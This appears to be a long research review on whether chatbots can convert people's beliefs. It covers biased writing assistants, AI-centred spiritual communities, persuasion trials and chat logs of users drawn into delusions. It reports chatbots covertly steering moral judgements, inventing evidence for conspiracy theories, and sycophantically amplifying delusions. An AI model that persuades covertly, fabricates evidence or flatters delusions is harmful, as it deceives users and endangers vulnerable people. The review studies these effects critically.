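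Memory across sessions could make such requests more effective. A chatbot that has stored the man's sentence can quote it back to him a month later, when he is wavering and a human friend would have forgotten the wording. It could also copy Riecken and ask the man to help it with its doubts. This would happen only if a designer intended it or the model learned it in training because it kept users talking.

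### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Many people now use AI to write what they post, so it can influence the positions they commit to publicly. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others used an assistant based on GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to suggest continuations that favored one side. People with a biased assistant were about twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it. In a survey afterwards, their own opinions had also moved in its direction.

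In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues report two later, larger experiments, with 2,582 people in total, on subjects such as the death penalty. Opinions again moved toward the assistant's side. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warning them about it, before or after they wrote, didn't remove the effect. The researchers also showed some people similar suggestions as plain text. Reading these influenced opinions less than writing with the assistant did, so something about writing with the suggestions added to the effect of the arguments themselves.

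This fits the replication, since in both cases people moved somewhat toward a view after writing in its favour. But participants wrote for researchers, and did not post under their own names to friends who might remind them of it later. The experiments therefore measure the effect of writing without that of reputation. A better test for conversion would have people write with biased or neutral assistants, publish half of the resulting texts on their real accounts, and compare their beliefs some months later, though an ethics committee might well object.

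The assistants also changed views on single issues. Changing someone's worldview would presumably take help with many posts, all leaning the same way. One company's writing tool could provide such help without anyone intending it, if its model had a consistent slant.

### AI-centred spiritual communities

Users can also make commitments to one another. Before 2025, people were already sharing prompts that led chatbots into mystical conversation. In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and Singler (2024) analyse two long exchanges between Shanahan and Claude 3 Opus. In one, the model discussed its supposed consciousness, and in the other it played Maitreya, the future Buddha. For both, Shanahan used or adapted opening prompts that others had posted online. Anyone who copies such a prompt can have a similar conversation and post it too, much as members of a church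 exchange testimonies.

In May 2025, Rolling Stone published *People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies*, based largely on interviews with partners and relatives. They described people who believed that ChatGPT had revealed the secrets of the universe to them or given them a sacred mission. The next month, 404 Media reported that moderators of a Reddit forum for AI enthusiasts had banned more than 100 users who thought they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one.

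*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), by Adele Lopez, gives the fullest description of a community, based on the public posts of many such users. Lopez found that around April 2025, people began posting manifestos, symbols and long messages written by their chatbots, often with a spiral theme. Some shared prompts meant to bring out the same character in other people's chatbots, and founded forums to do so. Lopez called the belief system "Spiralism", and Rolling Stone reported on it as a kind of cult in November 2025.

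These sources show that such groups exist, but not how large they are or what their members believe. Relatives see a lot, but they may be angry or frightened, and the people they describe often have no chance to reply. Forum posts come only from people who choose to post, and because chatbots wrote much of the text, a reader can't easily tell a believer from someone role-playing. Similar language doesn't prove that people influenced each other either. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk freely, usually drifted into spiritual themes, so strangers might get the same vocabulary from their models.

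Some of the accounts contain markers of conversion. Users describe themselves as awakened or chosen, and some have lost a marriage over this belief. None of these reports follows users long enough to show whether the change lasts, and some of the users seem to have been psychotic, which is different from converting.

If the communities are sincere, they give users a social group, which a chatbot alone cannot. A user who posts a testimony gets replies, acquires a reputation under that username and may start to guide newcomers. Anonymity would not necessarily protect such users from group pressure. In one version of their experiment, Deutsch and Gerard told students behind partitions that they were a team competing for theatre tickets. These students went along with wrong answers 12.47 times on average, about twice as often as students behind partitions who had no team.

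### Whether a private chat can commit anyone

A good objection to applying the idea of public commitment to chatbots is that most conversations with them are private. Nobody else sees what the user says, and he can delete it and later deny it. If people keep a belief because others would notice if they gave it up, a belief shared only with a chatbot should be easy to drop.

The line experiment suggests that privacy weakens commitment without removing it. Students who erased their notes still gave in less than students who wrote nothing, but more than those who signed. A chat falls somewhere between the erased note and the signed sheet. The user seldom signs anything, but the company usually keeps a record, and a chatbot with memory can refer to it. A user who treats the chatbot as a friend may also feel that someone has heard him. But Deutsch and Gerard remarked in 1955 that people might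 accept a "measuring or computing machine" as evidence without feeling any social pressure from it, and many users probably see a chatbot that way.

Privacy may matter more before a conversion than after it, because public commitment also protects old beliefs. A trade unionist who has argued for socialism at every family dinner for twenty years would find it embarrassing to tell his family that he had begun to doubt it, but he can try out the opposite view privately with a chatbot. That freedom is often good, since people need somewhere to think without an audience. But by the time his family hears his new opinions and starts to object, he may have been practising his answers for months.

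## Arguments and information: how far AI has moved beliefs in trials

Most experiments on AI persuasion test only what a chatbot can do by arguing with a paid volunteer for a few minutes, without the influence of friendship, crisis or public commitment. One conversation in these trials has typically moved opinions by 2 to 25 points on a 100-point scale. When researchers followed up most of a year later, nearly all of the change had gone.

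### Moral judgements

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a chatbot could shift people's moral judgements without telling them it was trying to. Their 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, had an average age of 23. Each rated eight acts on a scale from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly and a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. The chatbot discussed the act in four of the eight rounds and a harmless topic, such as cats and dogs, in the other four. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all the acts once more.

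The system prompt described the chatbot as a neutral ethics coach and forbade it to reveal that it had a goal. If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, for example by bringing up the pressures on the wrongdoer. If the rating was below 5, it argued for severity. If the rating was 5, it chose a direction at random. The table shows average ratings for the 26 people who had conversations in both directions and came back.

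| What the chatbot did | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Argued for severity | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatted about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. These ratings moved slightly in the chatbot's direction at first, but two weeks later they did not differ overall from those in the control rounds, although they had risen when the chatbot argued for severity. Teng and colleagues point out that they had told the chatbot to target immorality, not punishment. Still, someone who had really come to see an act as much worse would probably want it punished more.

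Regression to the mean is a more serious problem for the study than its small size. Suppose a woman's settled view of the teacher with the ruler is about 7, but she is irritable that day and says 8. When she rates the act again, she will probably say something closer to 7, whether or not a chatbot has argued with her. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, which is where they would have tended to drift anyway. The control group's flat average does not rule this out, because high ratings drifting down and low ratings drifting up can cancel out.

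Teng and colleagues answer this objection by splitting the control ratings into those above 5 and those below it. Neither group changed significantly during the five minutes of chat, but the ratings the chatbot argued about did. This is reasonable evidence that the conversations had an immediate effect.

Teng and colleagues' evidence that the effect lasted is much weaker. Between the second rating and the follow-up, the high control ratings fell significantly, as regression to the mean would predict, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this to mean that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two groups shrank. The best test would compare the total change from the first rating to the follow-up in persuaded ratings and in control ratings that started at a similar level, but they do not report this comparison.

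The control conversations were also about a different subject. Thinking about the teacher from several angles for five minutes might soften an extreme judgement even without any argument. In a better design, the chatbot would have pushed some ratings away from the middle.

Participants found the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants were unaware of the influence, but that doesn't follow, because people can recognise an attempt to persuade them and still like whoever is making it. Although the paper's title refers to moral values, the study measured judgements of eight acts that pilot participants had rated near the middle of the scale. Someone could become half a point more lenient about nepotism, for example, without any change in their values.

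### Conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are more relevant to conversion because some explain many events by one hidden cause, much like the master schemes that converts adopt. The first well-known trial in this area, a 2024 study, used ChatGPT to challenge a conspiracy theory that participants believed. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's summary, *Talking to AI can reduce conspiracy beliefs*, reports that belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. Participants also became more sceptical of other conspiracy theories.

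Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI could promote conspiracy theories as well as it could debunk them. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. A model then argued for or against the theory. Its instructions allowed it to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

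| Model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The model was not consistently more persuasive when it argued against the conspiracy theories, although nearly all of them were false. Participants rated its arguments as stronger when it argued for a theory. They may have enjoyed hearing that their suspicions were right.

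By contrast, a fourth model in the last experiment, GPT-5.2, usually argued against a theory when told to promote it, so belief fell by 14 points. It tried to promote the theory in only 21% of these conversations.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments also helped, partly because the model then sometimes argued against the theory. But when it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of its usual effect. It could mislead people by choosing true facts and leaving out context. This is a problem for any safeguard that checks claims one at a time.

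The new beliefs were easy to reverse. After the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy learned that the AI might have lied to them, and then a second chatbot went through the false claims. Their belief fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, rose to 99% after talking to GPT-4o, and fell to 10% after the correction. If confidence in a claim can change that much in both directions within one session, the person's worldview probably doesn't depend much on it. However, the correction came immediately, before anyone had time to tell friends about the theory or read more about it.

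In the last experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation. When the model had argued against the conspiracy, the proportion who said they would probably share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. Arguments in favour had much less effect. Claude and Grok each raised that proportion by about 9 points, an increase that was not quite statistically significant, even though they had moved private belief by more than 20. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about spreading something that might be false. If so, many people whom a chatbot persuades of a strange belief will keep it to themselves, and will not feel pressure to stay consistent with a public declaration.

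These participants were unsure to begin with, but conversion requires someone to give up a view they hold. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a study of 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one such theory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued against the theory with some of them, while others discussed working from home or read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The debate lowered belief by 13 points more than the chat about working from home did. The debate had less effect on participants who believed most strongly in antisemitic theories generally.

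Average belief in the debate group fell from 82 to 67, and was 70 a month later. Participants had kept most of the change, but belief in the comparison group had also fallen. This was regression to the mean again, since the study had recruited people with high ratings. Rabb and colleagues therefore estimated that about half the effect remained. An average of 70 also means that many participants had become less certain of the theory but still thought it was probably true, which is different from leaving a worldview.

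### Political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trials. In them, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The most persuasive standard version of GPT-4o moved opinion by almost 12 points compared with a control group. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word written message for one model and 52% more persuasive for another. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the effect.

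Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both sets of trials, report that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump moved Americans' preferences by 2 or 3 points, and that about a third of this remained a month later. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points. In Canada and Poland, opponents of a candidate moved by up to about 10 points. Perhaps the effect was smaller in the United States because Americans had already heard most of the arguments about Trump. If so, the views that matter most to people may be harder to move than an opinion on one of 707 policy questions.

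Both teams found that facts, or statements that looked like facts, accounted for much of the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models eight strategies. Telling a model to concentrate on information produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Strategies that appealed to the listener's moral values, or drew out their experiences, were less persuasive than the simple instruction to persuade.

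Fitting the argument to the person added only 0.43 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But the models in these trials had little information about the people they addressed. At most, Hackenburg and colleagues gave theirs the person's opinion, a short explanation of it and nine facts such as age and party. The trials do not show how persuasive a model could be with the more personal details a companion chatbot might have, such as that a user has not spoken for years to their father, a preacher.

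The evidence about facts is also less consistent for voting intentions. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbot to avoid facts, its effect on intentions to vote for the Canadian Conservative Pierre Poilievre fell from 7.2 percentage points to 2.5. They found no significant drop for his rival Mark Carney or for either Polish candidate.

People can reason well from what an AI tells them and still be deceived, because in these trials the evidence often didn't have to be accurate to persuade. The methods that made models more persuasive in the British experiments also made them less accurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) found that false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and that people whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that it had lied.

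### Experts, petitions and the months afterwards

This second paper compared AI with skilled human persuaders in typed conversations about ten British policy questions. The humans included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the questions, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more. When the researchers limited AI to the length and speed of human messages, the advantage disappeared. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted ones about 12.

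The follow-up lasted much longer than those of earlier trials. Five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Some of the AI's effect seems to last, but about 85% of it had disappeared. Trials that stop after a month make persuasion look more lasting than it is.

AI also persuaded people to give money away. When participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, those who had talked to AI gave 21 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave 7 pence more. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

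*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to AI made people more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address. It raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Of eight strategies, giving information about the issue was the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting people to sign. Asking for small commitments first, or helping people plan exactly what they would do, got slightly more people to sign. The experiments could have missed a modest link between changing opinions and prompting action, because they compared few versions and the number of signatures differed little between them.

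The effect on opinion was mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the effect on signing was mainly among people who already supported it. Lofland and Stark's total converts both change their view and act on it, but a trial can report large average changes in opinion and behaviour even if hardly anyone changed in both.

### What a 3-point shift can hide

An average change in belief also doesn't show how many people converted. Suppose 1,000 people talk to a chatbot that promotes a strict new creed, and their average belief in it rises by 3 points out of 100. Everyone may have moved from 20 to 23, in which case nobody converted. Or 30 people may have gone from complete disbelief (0) to complete certainty (100) while the other 970 did not move, which would produce the same average.

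The average can even hide people moving in opposite directions. If 500 people moved 20 points towards the creed and the other 500 moved 14 points away from it, the average change would again be 3 points. Researchers often report the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's changes vary, but it would be about 17 points both in this case and in the one with 30 sudden believers. Readers would need the full distribution to distinguish the two cases.

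Costello and colleagues published the distribution of belief changes for their first experiment. Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory had average effects of nearly the same size, but 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. That 16% accounted for more than half of the 12-point average fall, since 16% of 40 is 6.4. Small changes were more common when the model argued in favour.

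This fits the idea that argument is better at getting people to give up an old view than to adopt a new one. Another possible explanation is that the theories were false, so the arguments against them were better. An experiment with moral or religious views, where nobody can check the answer, would help separate these explanations.

Counts of people who changed sides are more informative than averages, but they can also mislead. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, about one in 25 Americans and about one in ten people in Canada and Poland changed their voting intention in the trials by Lin and colleagues. In the comparison with human experts, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI. The researchers call this "converting opponents", but it can include someone who moved only from 45 to 55, just across the middle of the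 scale.

Trials of this size also reveal little about rare outcomes. If one person in 10,000 converted after a conversation, a trial with 4,000 participants would probably include no converts. The same rate among 800 million users would mean 80,000 people. The trials can't rule out such a rate, but there is no evidence that the true rate is anywhere near that high, particularly as most chatbots are not trying to convert anyone.

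### The trials against the five markers

None of these trials examined whether people gave a different account of themselves or their past. The petition experiments came closest, because one strategy encouraged people to see themselves as the kind of person who acts on such causes. The table shows the trials' results on the other four markers. A dash means the main results include no measure of that marker.

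| Trial | Breadth of change | Persistence | Costly action | Company and trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Little effect on punishment | Two weeks, but doubtful | – | – |
| 2024 conspiracy study | Other conspiracy theories too | Two months | Only intentions to challenge believers | – |
| Costello and colleagues | Other conspiracy theories too | Not followed up; correction reversed it | Imaginary posts | Slightly more trust in AI |
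| Rabb and colleagues | Warmer towards Jews, if unfavourable before | About half at one month | – | – |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | – | 36–42% at one month | – | – |
| Lin and colleagues | Candidate preference and intended vote | About a third at one month | Only voting intentions | – |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, with experts | – | 14% after five to ten months | Part of a £1 bonus | – |
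| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, with petitions | Views of the cause and its organisation | – | Signatures and small donations | – |

In both studies that measured effects on other beliefs, arguing about one conspiracy theory also affected belief in others. Rabb and colleagues found that people who had viewed Jews unfavourably became about 7 points warmer towards them than the comparison group, although nobody had asked them to. A month later, this effect was no longer clear in a direct comparison of the groups. A single conversation can therefore affect related beliefs, but nothing suggests that participants began to explain their work, their marriage or the news differently.

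The actions in these trials took little time or money. Signing a petition takes a minute, and participants could give away at most a bonus of a few pounds. By comparison, members of the sect that Lofland and Stark studied handed over their wages.

In the conspiracy experiments, people who already trusted AI were easier to persuade, whether the model argued for or against the conspiracy. When it argued for the conspiracy, the conversations also raised that trust by about half a point on a 7-point scale, which would presumably make the next conversation slightly more persuasive. Suspicion of the model makes people harder to persuade, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. These results don't show whether participants began to trust their friends, newspapers or priests any less.

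The volunteers in the election trials also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, and researchers paid people to keep reading. Outside a trial, someone who dislikes a chatbot's argument can close the window. On the other hand, nearly all of these effects come from a single conversation of five to fifteen minutes, whereas a convert in the sect Lofland and Stark studied heard the doctrine every day from people she lived with. Hackenburg and colleagues recommend testing whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it, since people can go back to a chatbot as often as they like.

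## Intensive interaction and feedback over long conversations

Lofland and Stark found that verbal converts became total converts only through daily contact with committed members. The persuasion trials mostly tested one short conversation, so they give little idea of what weeks of daily contact with a chatbot might do. The best evidence on that comes from the chat logs of 19 people who showed signs of delusion while using chatbots. These people are an extreme group, and delusion is not the same as conversion, but their logs show how a user and a chatbot can build a belief together.

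### How an idea grows

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he keeps waking at 3:33 and asks whether it means anything. The chatbot calls this a perceptive question and lists what the number has meant in various traditions. The next night he mentions that a receipt came to $3.33, and the chatbot connects the two. By the third week they have names for the signs and a theory about who is sending them. Each message adds only a little to what they have already agreed on, so he may never ask how likely the whole theory is.

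In a persuasion trial, the chatbot starts with a conclusion and argues for it. In this case, the man supplies the idea himself and has weeks to get used to it. He also does much of the arguing, which may make him favor the idea more. Students in the 2024 dissonance replication came to like a policy slightly better after writing arguments for it.

Nobody else takes part in the conversation. One student left Lofland and Stark's sect because his wife could not accept its doctrine, but this man's wife can object only if he tells her about the signs. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, add that a friend eventually gets tired or irritated, whereas a chatbot continues as long as the user does. They cite a press report about a 47-year-old man with no history of mental illness who spent more than 300 hours in such conversations. They also cite an analysis of 1,319 conversations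 in which GPT-4o matched the user's style almost at once, while users moved gradually towards the chatbot's.

### The logs of 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 4,761 conversations from people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group for such users. Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was about 82, so a few must have been very long. Most of the chats whose model the researchers could identify were with GPT-4o, which was known for its sycophancy.

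Nine of the users developed pseudoscientific theories, for example about faster-than-light travel, and nine discussed whether AI was sentient. One wrote at length as a prophet uniting figures from several religions and tried to found a church.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some sign of sycophancy. That figure probably overstates the flattery, because it includes messages that only summed up what the user had said, as a good therapist might. But in 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. They often rephrased an idea, extended it and then declared it important. When one user suggested that an inability to feel stillness might prevent an AI from being sentient, the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". Chatbots also sometimes dismissed evidence against a user's idea, much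 as members of the sect had blamed a newcomer's doubts on Satan.

### A model of mutual influence

In these logs, the chatbots may have led people into delusion or merely echoed people who were already deluded. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), named after a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other, had proposed a third possibility, that chatbot and user strengthen each other's false beliefs. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using 390,447 messages from the same 19 people.

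A language model first labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, meaning the writer seemed to believe something impossible or highly implausible. It labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as delusional. Mehta and colleagues then estimated how strongly earlier delusional messages predicted later ones along four pathways: from chatbot to user, from user to chatbot, and from each to their own later messages.

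For a user's message, the equation is:

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 to them multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The baseline, α, is the log-odds when there have been no earlier delusional messages. The variable z₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's delusional messages, and z₂ is that of the user's own. The two β coefficients determine how strongly each influence affects the log-odds. The equation for the chatbot's messages has the same form, with its own baseline and coefficients.

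Each delusional message acts as an impulse that fades exponentially. Before each new message, the model updates every z like this:

new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + u)

Here u is the number of delusional messages that have arrived along that pathway since the same speaker's last message, and λ is the rate of decay. The half-life, ln 2 / λ, is the number of turns by the influenced speaker it takes for the influence to halve. The table gives the average estimates for the 19 people. Its last column shows how much each pathway added to the log-odds, averaged over all the messages it could affect.

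| Pathway | Strength (β) | Decay rate (λ) | Half-life in turns | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The average user's baseline was −2.98, which is about a 5% chance that a message endorses a delusion. If the chatbot has just endorsed one, the chance for the user's next message rises to about 8%. Adding the full coefficient of 1.25 would raise it to 15%, but in the update rule an impulse decays once before it has any effect. With a decay rate of 0.86, only 42% of the impulse is left by the user's next message, so the 1.25 becomes 0.53. If the chatbot then drops the subject and the user does not take it up, the chance falls to 6% one message later.

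The same correction shrinks the user's apparently large effect on the chatbot from 5.68 to about 1.25, because only 22% of the effect remains after the first decay. One delusional message from the user therefore raises the chance of a delusional reply from 7% to about 21%.

Impulses that arrive close together add up. If the chatbot endorses a delusion before every one of the user's messages, the user's chance of sending a delusional message rises from 8% to 10% and then levels off at about 11%, when earlier impulses fade as fast as new ones are added. Impulses from the user's own messages fade more slowly, so they build up further. After a long run of delusional messages, the user would have about a 50% chance of sending another if the chatbot had endorsed none of them, and about a 72% chance if it had endorsed the delusion every time. Constant agreement from the chatbot therefore adds about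 6 percentage points for a user who has shown no sign of the belief, and more than 20 for one who already keeps expressing it.

The strongest influence overall was that of the chatbots' earlier messages on their later ones. For about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, their own earlier messages had raised the odds of a delusional reply more than sevenfold. This makes sense because a language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own messages. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the user pushes it. If they are right, sycophancy is only part of the problem, because a chatbot may keep endorsing an idea after the user has stopped pressing it.

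To test whether the chatbots influenced the users, Mehta and colleagues refitted the model without the pathway from chatbot to user. The log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits the data, fell from −128,698.67 for the full model to −130,192.91 for this one-way model. Twice the difference is about 2,988, and with three extra parameters in the full model, anything above about 16 would be significant at the 0.1% level. The one-way model clearly fits worse, but with this many messages the test would detect even a weak influence, and the extra pathway improved the log-likelihood by only about 1%.

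### Prediction, labels and selection

The comparison shows that chatbots' messages help predict what users write next, but not that they cause it. Suppose a user becomes more and more certain of a theory over one sleepless night. The labels record whether a message endorses a delusion but not how strongly, so they would not show this change. If the chatbot responds to the growing certainty, its reply will predict the user's next message even if it had no influence on it. An experiment could show whether chatbots' messages have an effect, but as Mehta and colleagues say, it would be unethical to lead people into long delusional episodes.

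The labels are rough. For about a third of the user messages that the language model labelled delusional, most of the human raters disagreed with the label, though the raters also often disagreed with each other. The model also used the three preceding messages as context. If a strange reply from the chatbot made the model more likely to label the user's next message delusional, some of the apparent influence would come from the labelling.

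The sample also leaves out the most useful comparison group, people who talk to a chatbot for just as long and get just as much flattery without developing delusions. The participants thought a chatbot had harmed them, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so the results can't show how common such people are.

The model also captures little of what happens over weeks. It resets every z to zero at the start of each conversation, so nothing carries over from the last one. Even the chatbot's influence on itself was detectable for only about 17 of its messages, and its influence on the user for about nine of the user's. In reality, things did carry over, as when one user had the chatbot write a ritual message to preserve its personality and pasted it into one new conversation after another. Memory across sessions would make this pasting unnecessary. *It Is the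 Journey, Not the Destination* reports that many clinicians see a minority of users drift towards delusions or very questionable convictions over days or weeks, but nobody has yet modelled that slower process with data like these.

### Whether chatbots cause delusions

Some researchers doubt that chatbots cause delusions. People with psychosis have long built the technology of their time into their beliefs. In 1810 a London patient, James Tilly Matthews, believed that a machine called an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Slovenian psychiatric records show a rise in delusions of outside control after radio and television arrived. It also describes an American cohort, first reported in *'The algorithm is hacked'* by Burns,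 Nelson and colleagues, in which about half of the patients with delusions had some that involved technology. The odds of having such delusions rose by about 15% a year between 2016 and 2024.

On this view, technology gives a delusion its content, but the illness would have appeared anyway. The records describe people who were already patients, so they can show that more delusions came to involve smartphones, but not whether smartphones made anyone ill.

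*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) borrows the phrase "old wine in new bottles" to describe the reported cases. It argues that if chatbots could produce psychosis in healthy people, clinicians would probably be seeing far more of it, given how many people use chatbots. It also compares "AI-induced psychosis" to "job loss psychosis", a label that would treat one event in a complicated history as the cause. These are good reasons to avoid the term "AI-induced psychosis", but the argument from the number of cases is less convincing, because a harm too rare for any one clinic to notice could still affect thousands of users.

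Augustin and colleagues think chatbots may differ from earlier technologies such as radio because they answer the user. A man who believed his television was sending him messages had to work out the details himself, whereas a chatbot can supply them. One user asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages on a receipt for Chinese food, and it reportedly found references to his mother, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. Carlbring and Andersson (2025) defend the older view in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, but even they accept that a technology that talks back may change the risk.

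Medical records suggest that when chatbots contribute to psychosis, they mostly worsen existing symptoms. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at an American medical centre and found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had set off new ones in a previously healthy person in only three. Twenty-five of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication. The true number of cases could be much higher, because the search could find only those in which a clinician had mentioned AI in the notes.

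Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among patients who used chatbots without apparent harm. People may be especially easy to influence early in an illness, when they are still trying to make sense of it. Or clinicians may ask more about possible triggers when someone first becomes ill.

Single cases are even harder to interpret. *You're Not Crazy* describes a woman who developed psychosis for the first time while using chatbots intensively, recovered, and relapsed three months later. By then she had resumed long chatbot sessions, but she had also stopped taking antipsychotics and restarted prescription stimulants. Cause and effect can also run in both directions. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* points out that people who are already vulnerable may use chatbots more intensively, which may then make them worse.

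On present evidence, chatbots probably worsen delusions in some people who are already ill or becoming ill. It is still unknown whether they can cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

### Delusion and conversion

The standard American psychiatric manual defines delusions as beliefs that do not change despite conflicting evidence. Many converts' beliefs would meet this definition, which is one reason Nielsen and Osler find it inadequate. They put more weight on whether people have lost touch with the shared world and can no longer see how strange their view looks to others.

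A woman who becomes a Catholic shares her new beliefs with a billion other people. Her priest can correct her if she misunderstands them, and she gains a parish even if she loses some old friends. A man who thinks his receipts contain messages meant only for him has no fellow believers to correct him, and he may lose his friends without gaining new ones. His belief may also be temporary. Nielsen and Osler hypothesize that many of the reported cases could be a brief psychosis that comes on suddenly and clears up within days or weeks.

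The boundary is not always so clear. *From culture to subculture* gives the example of "gangstalking", the belief that organised groups are following and harassing the believer. Psychiatrists have traditionally recognised delusions partly by whether anyone else shares them, but thousands of people share this one online. The user who tried to found a church is also hard to classify. He had no existing creed to convert to, but anyone who joined him might have been a convert.

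Nielsen and Osler also describe existential drift, a gradual shift in a person's sense of what is real and ordinary. It need not involve delusion and looks more like conversion. Other people normally keep this sense in check because they have views of their own. A chatbot seems to provide the same check, so the user still feels in touch with a shared world while moving into a private one. Existential drift could explain a broad change in outlook with no single bizarre belief, but so far it is a philosophical proposal without supporting data.

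The feedback that Mehta and colleagues describe could in principle sustain ordinary religious or political beliefs, not only delusions. Its effect on these beliefs might be weaker, because a user drawn to Islam or socialism can compare what the chatbot says with books and the views of other believers.

### Model agents that radicalise each other

Researchers can't ethically try to radicalise people, so some use simulations instead. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had one language model play 3,309 characters based on respondents to an American social survey. A second copy of the model talked to each character for 30 turns and tried to make one of the character's beliefs more extreme.

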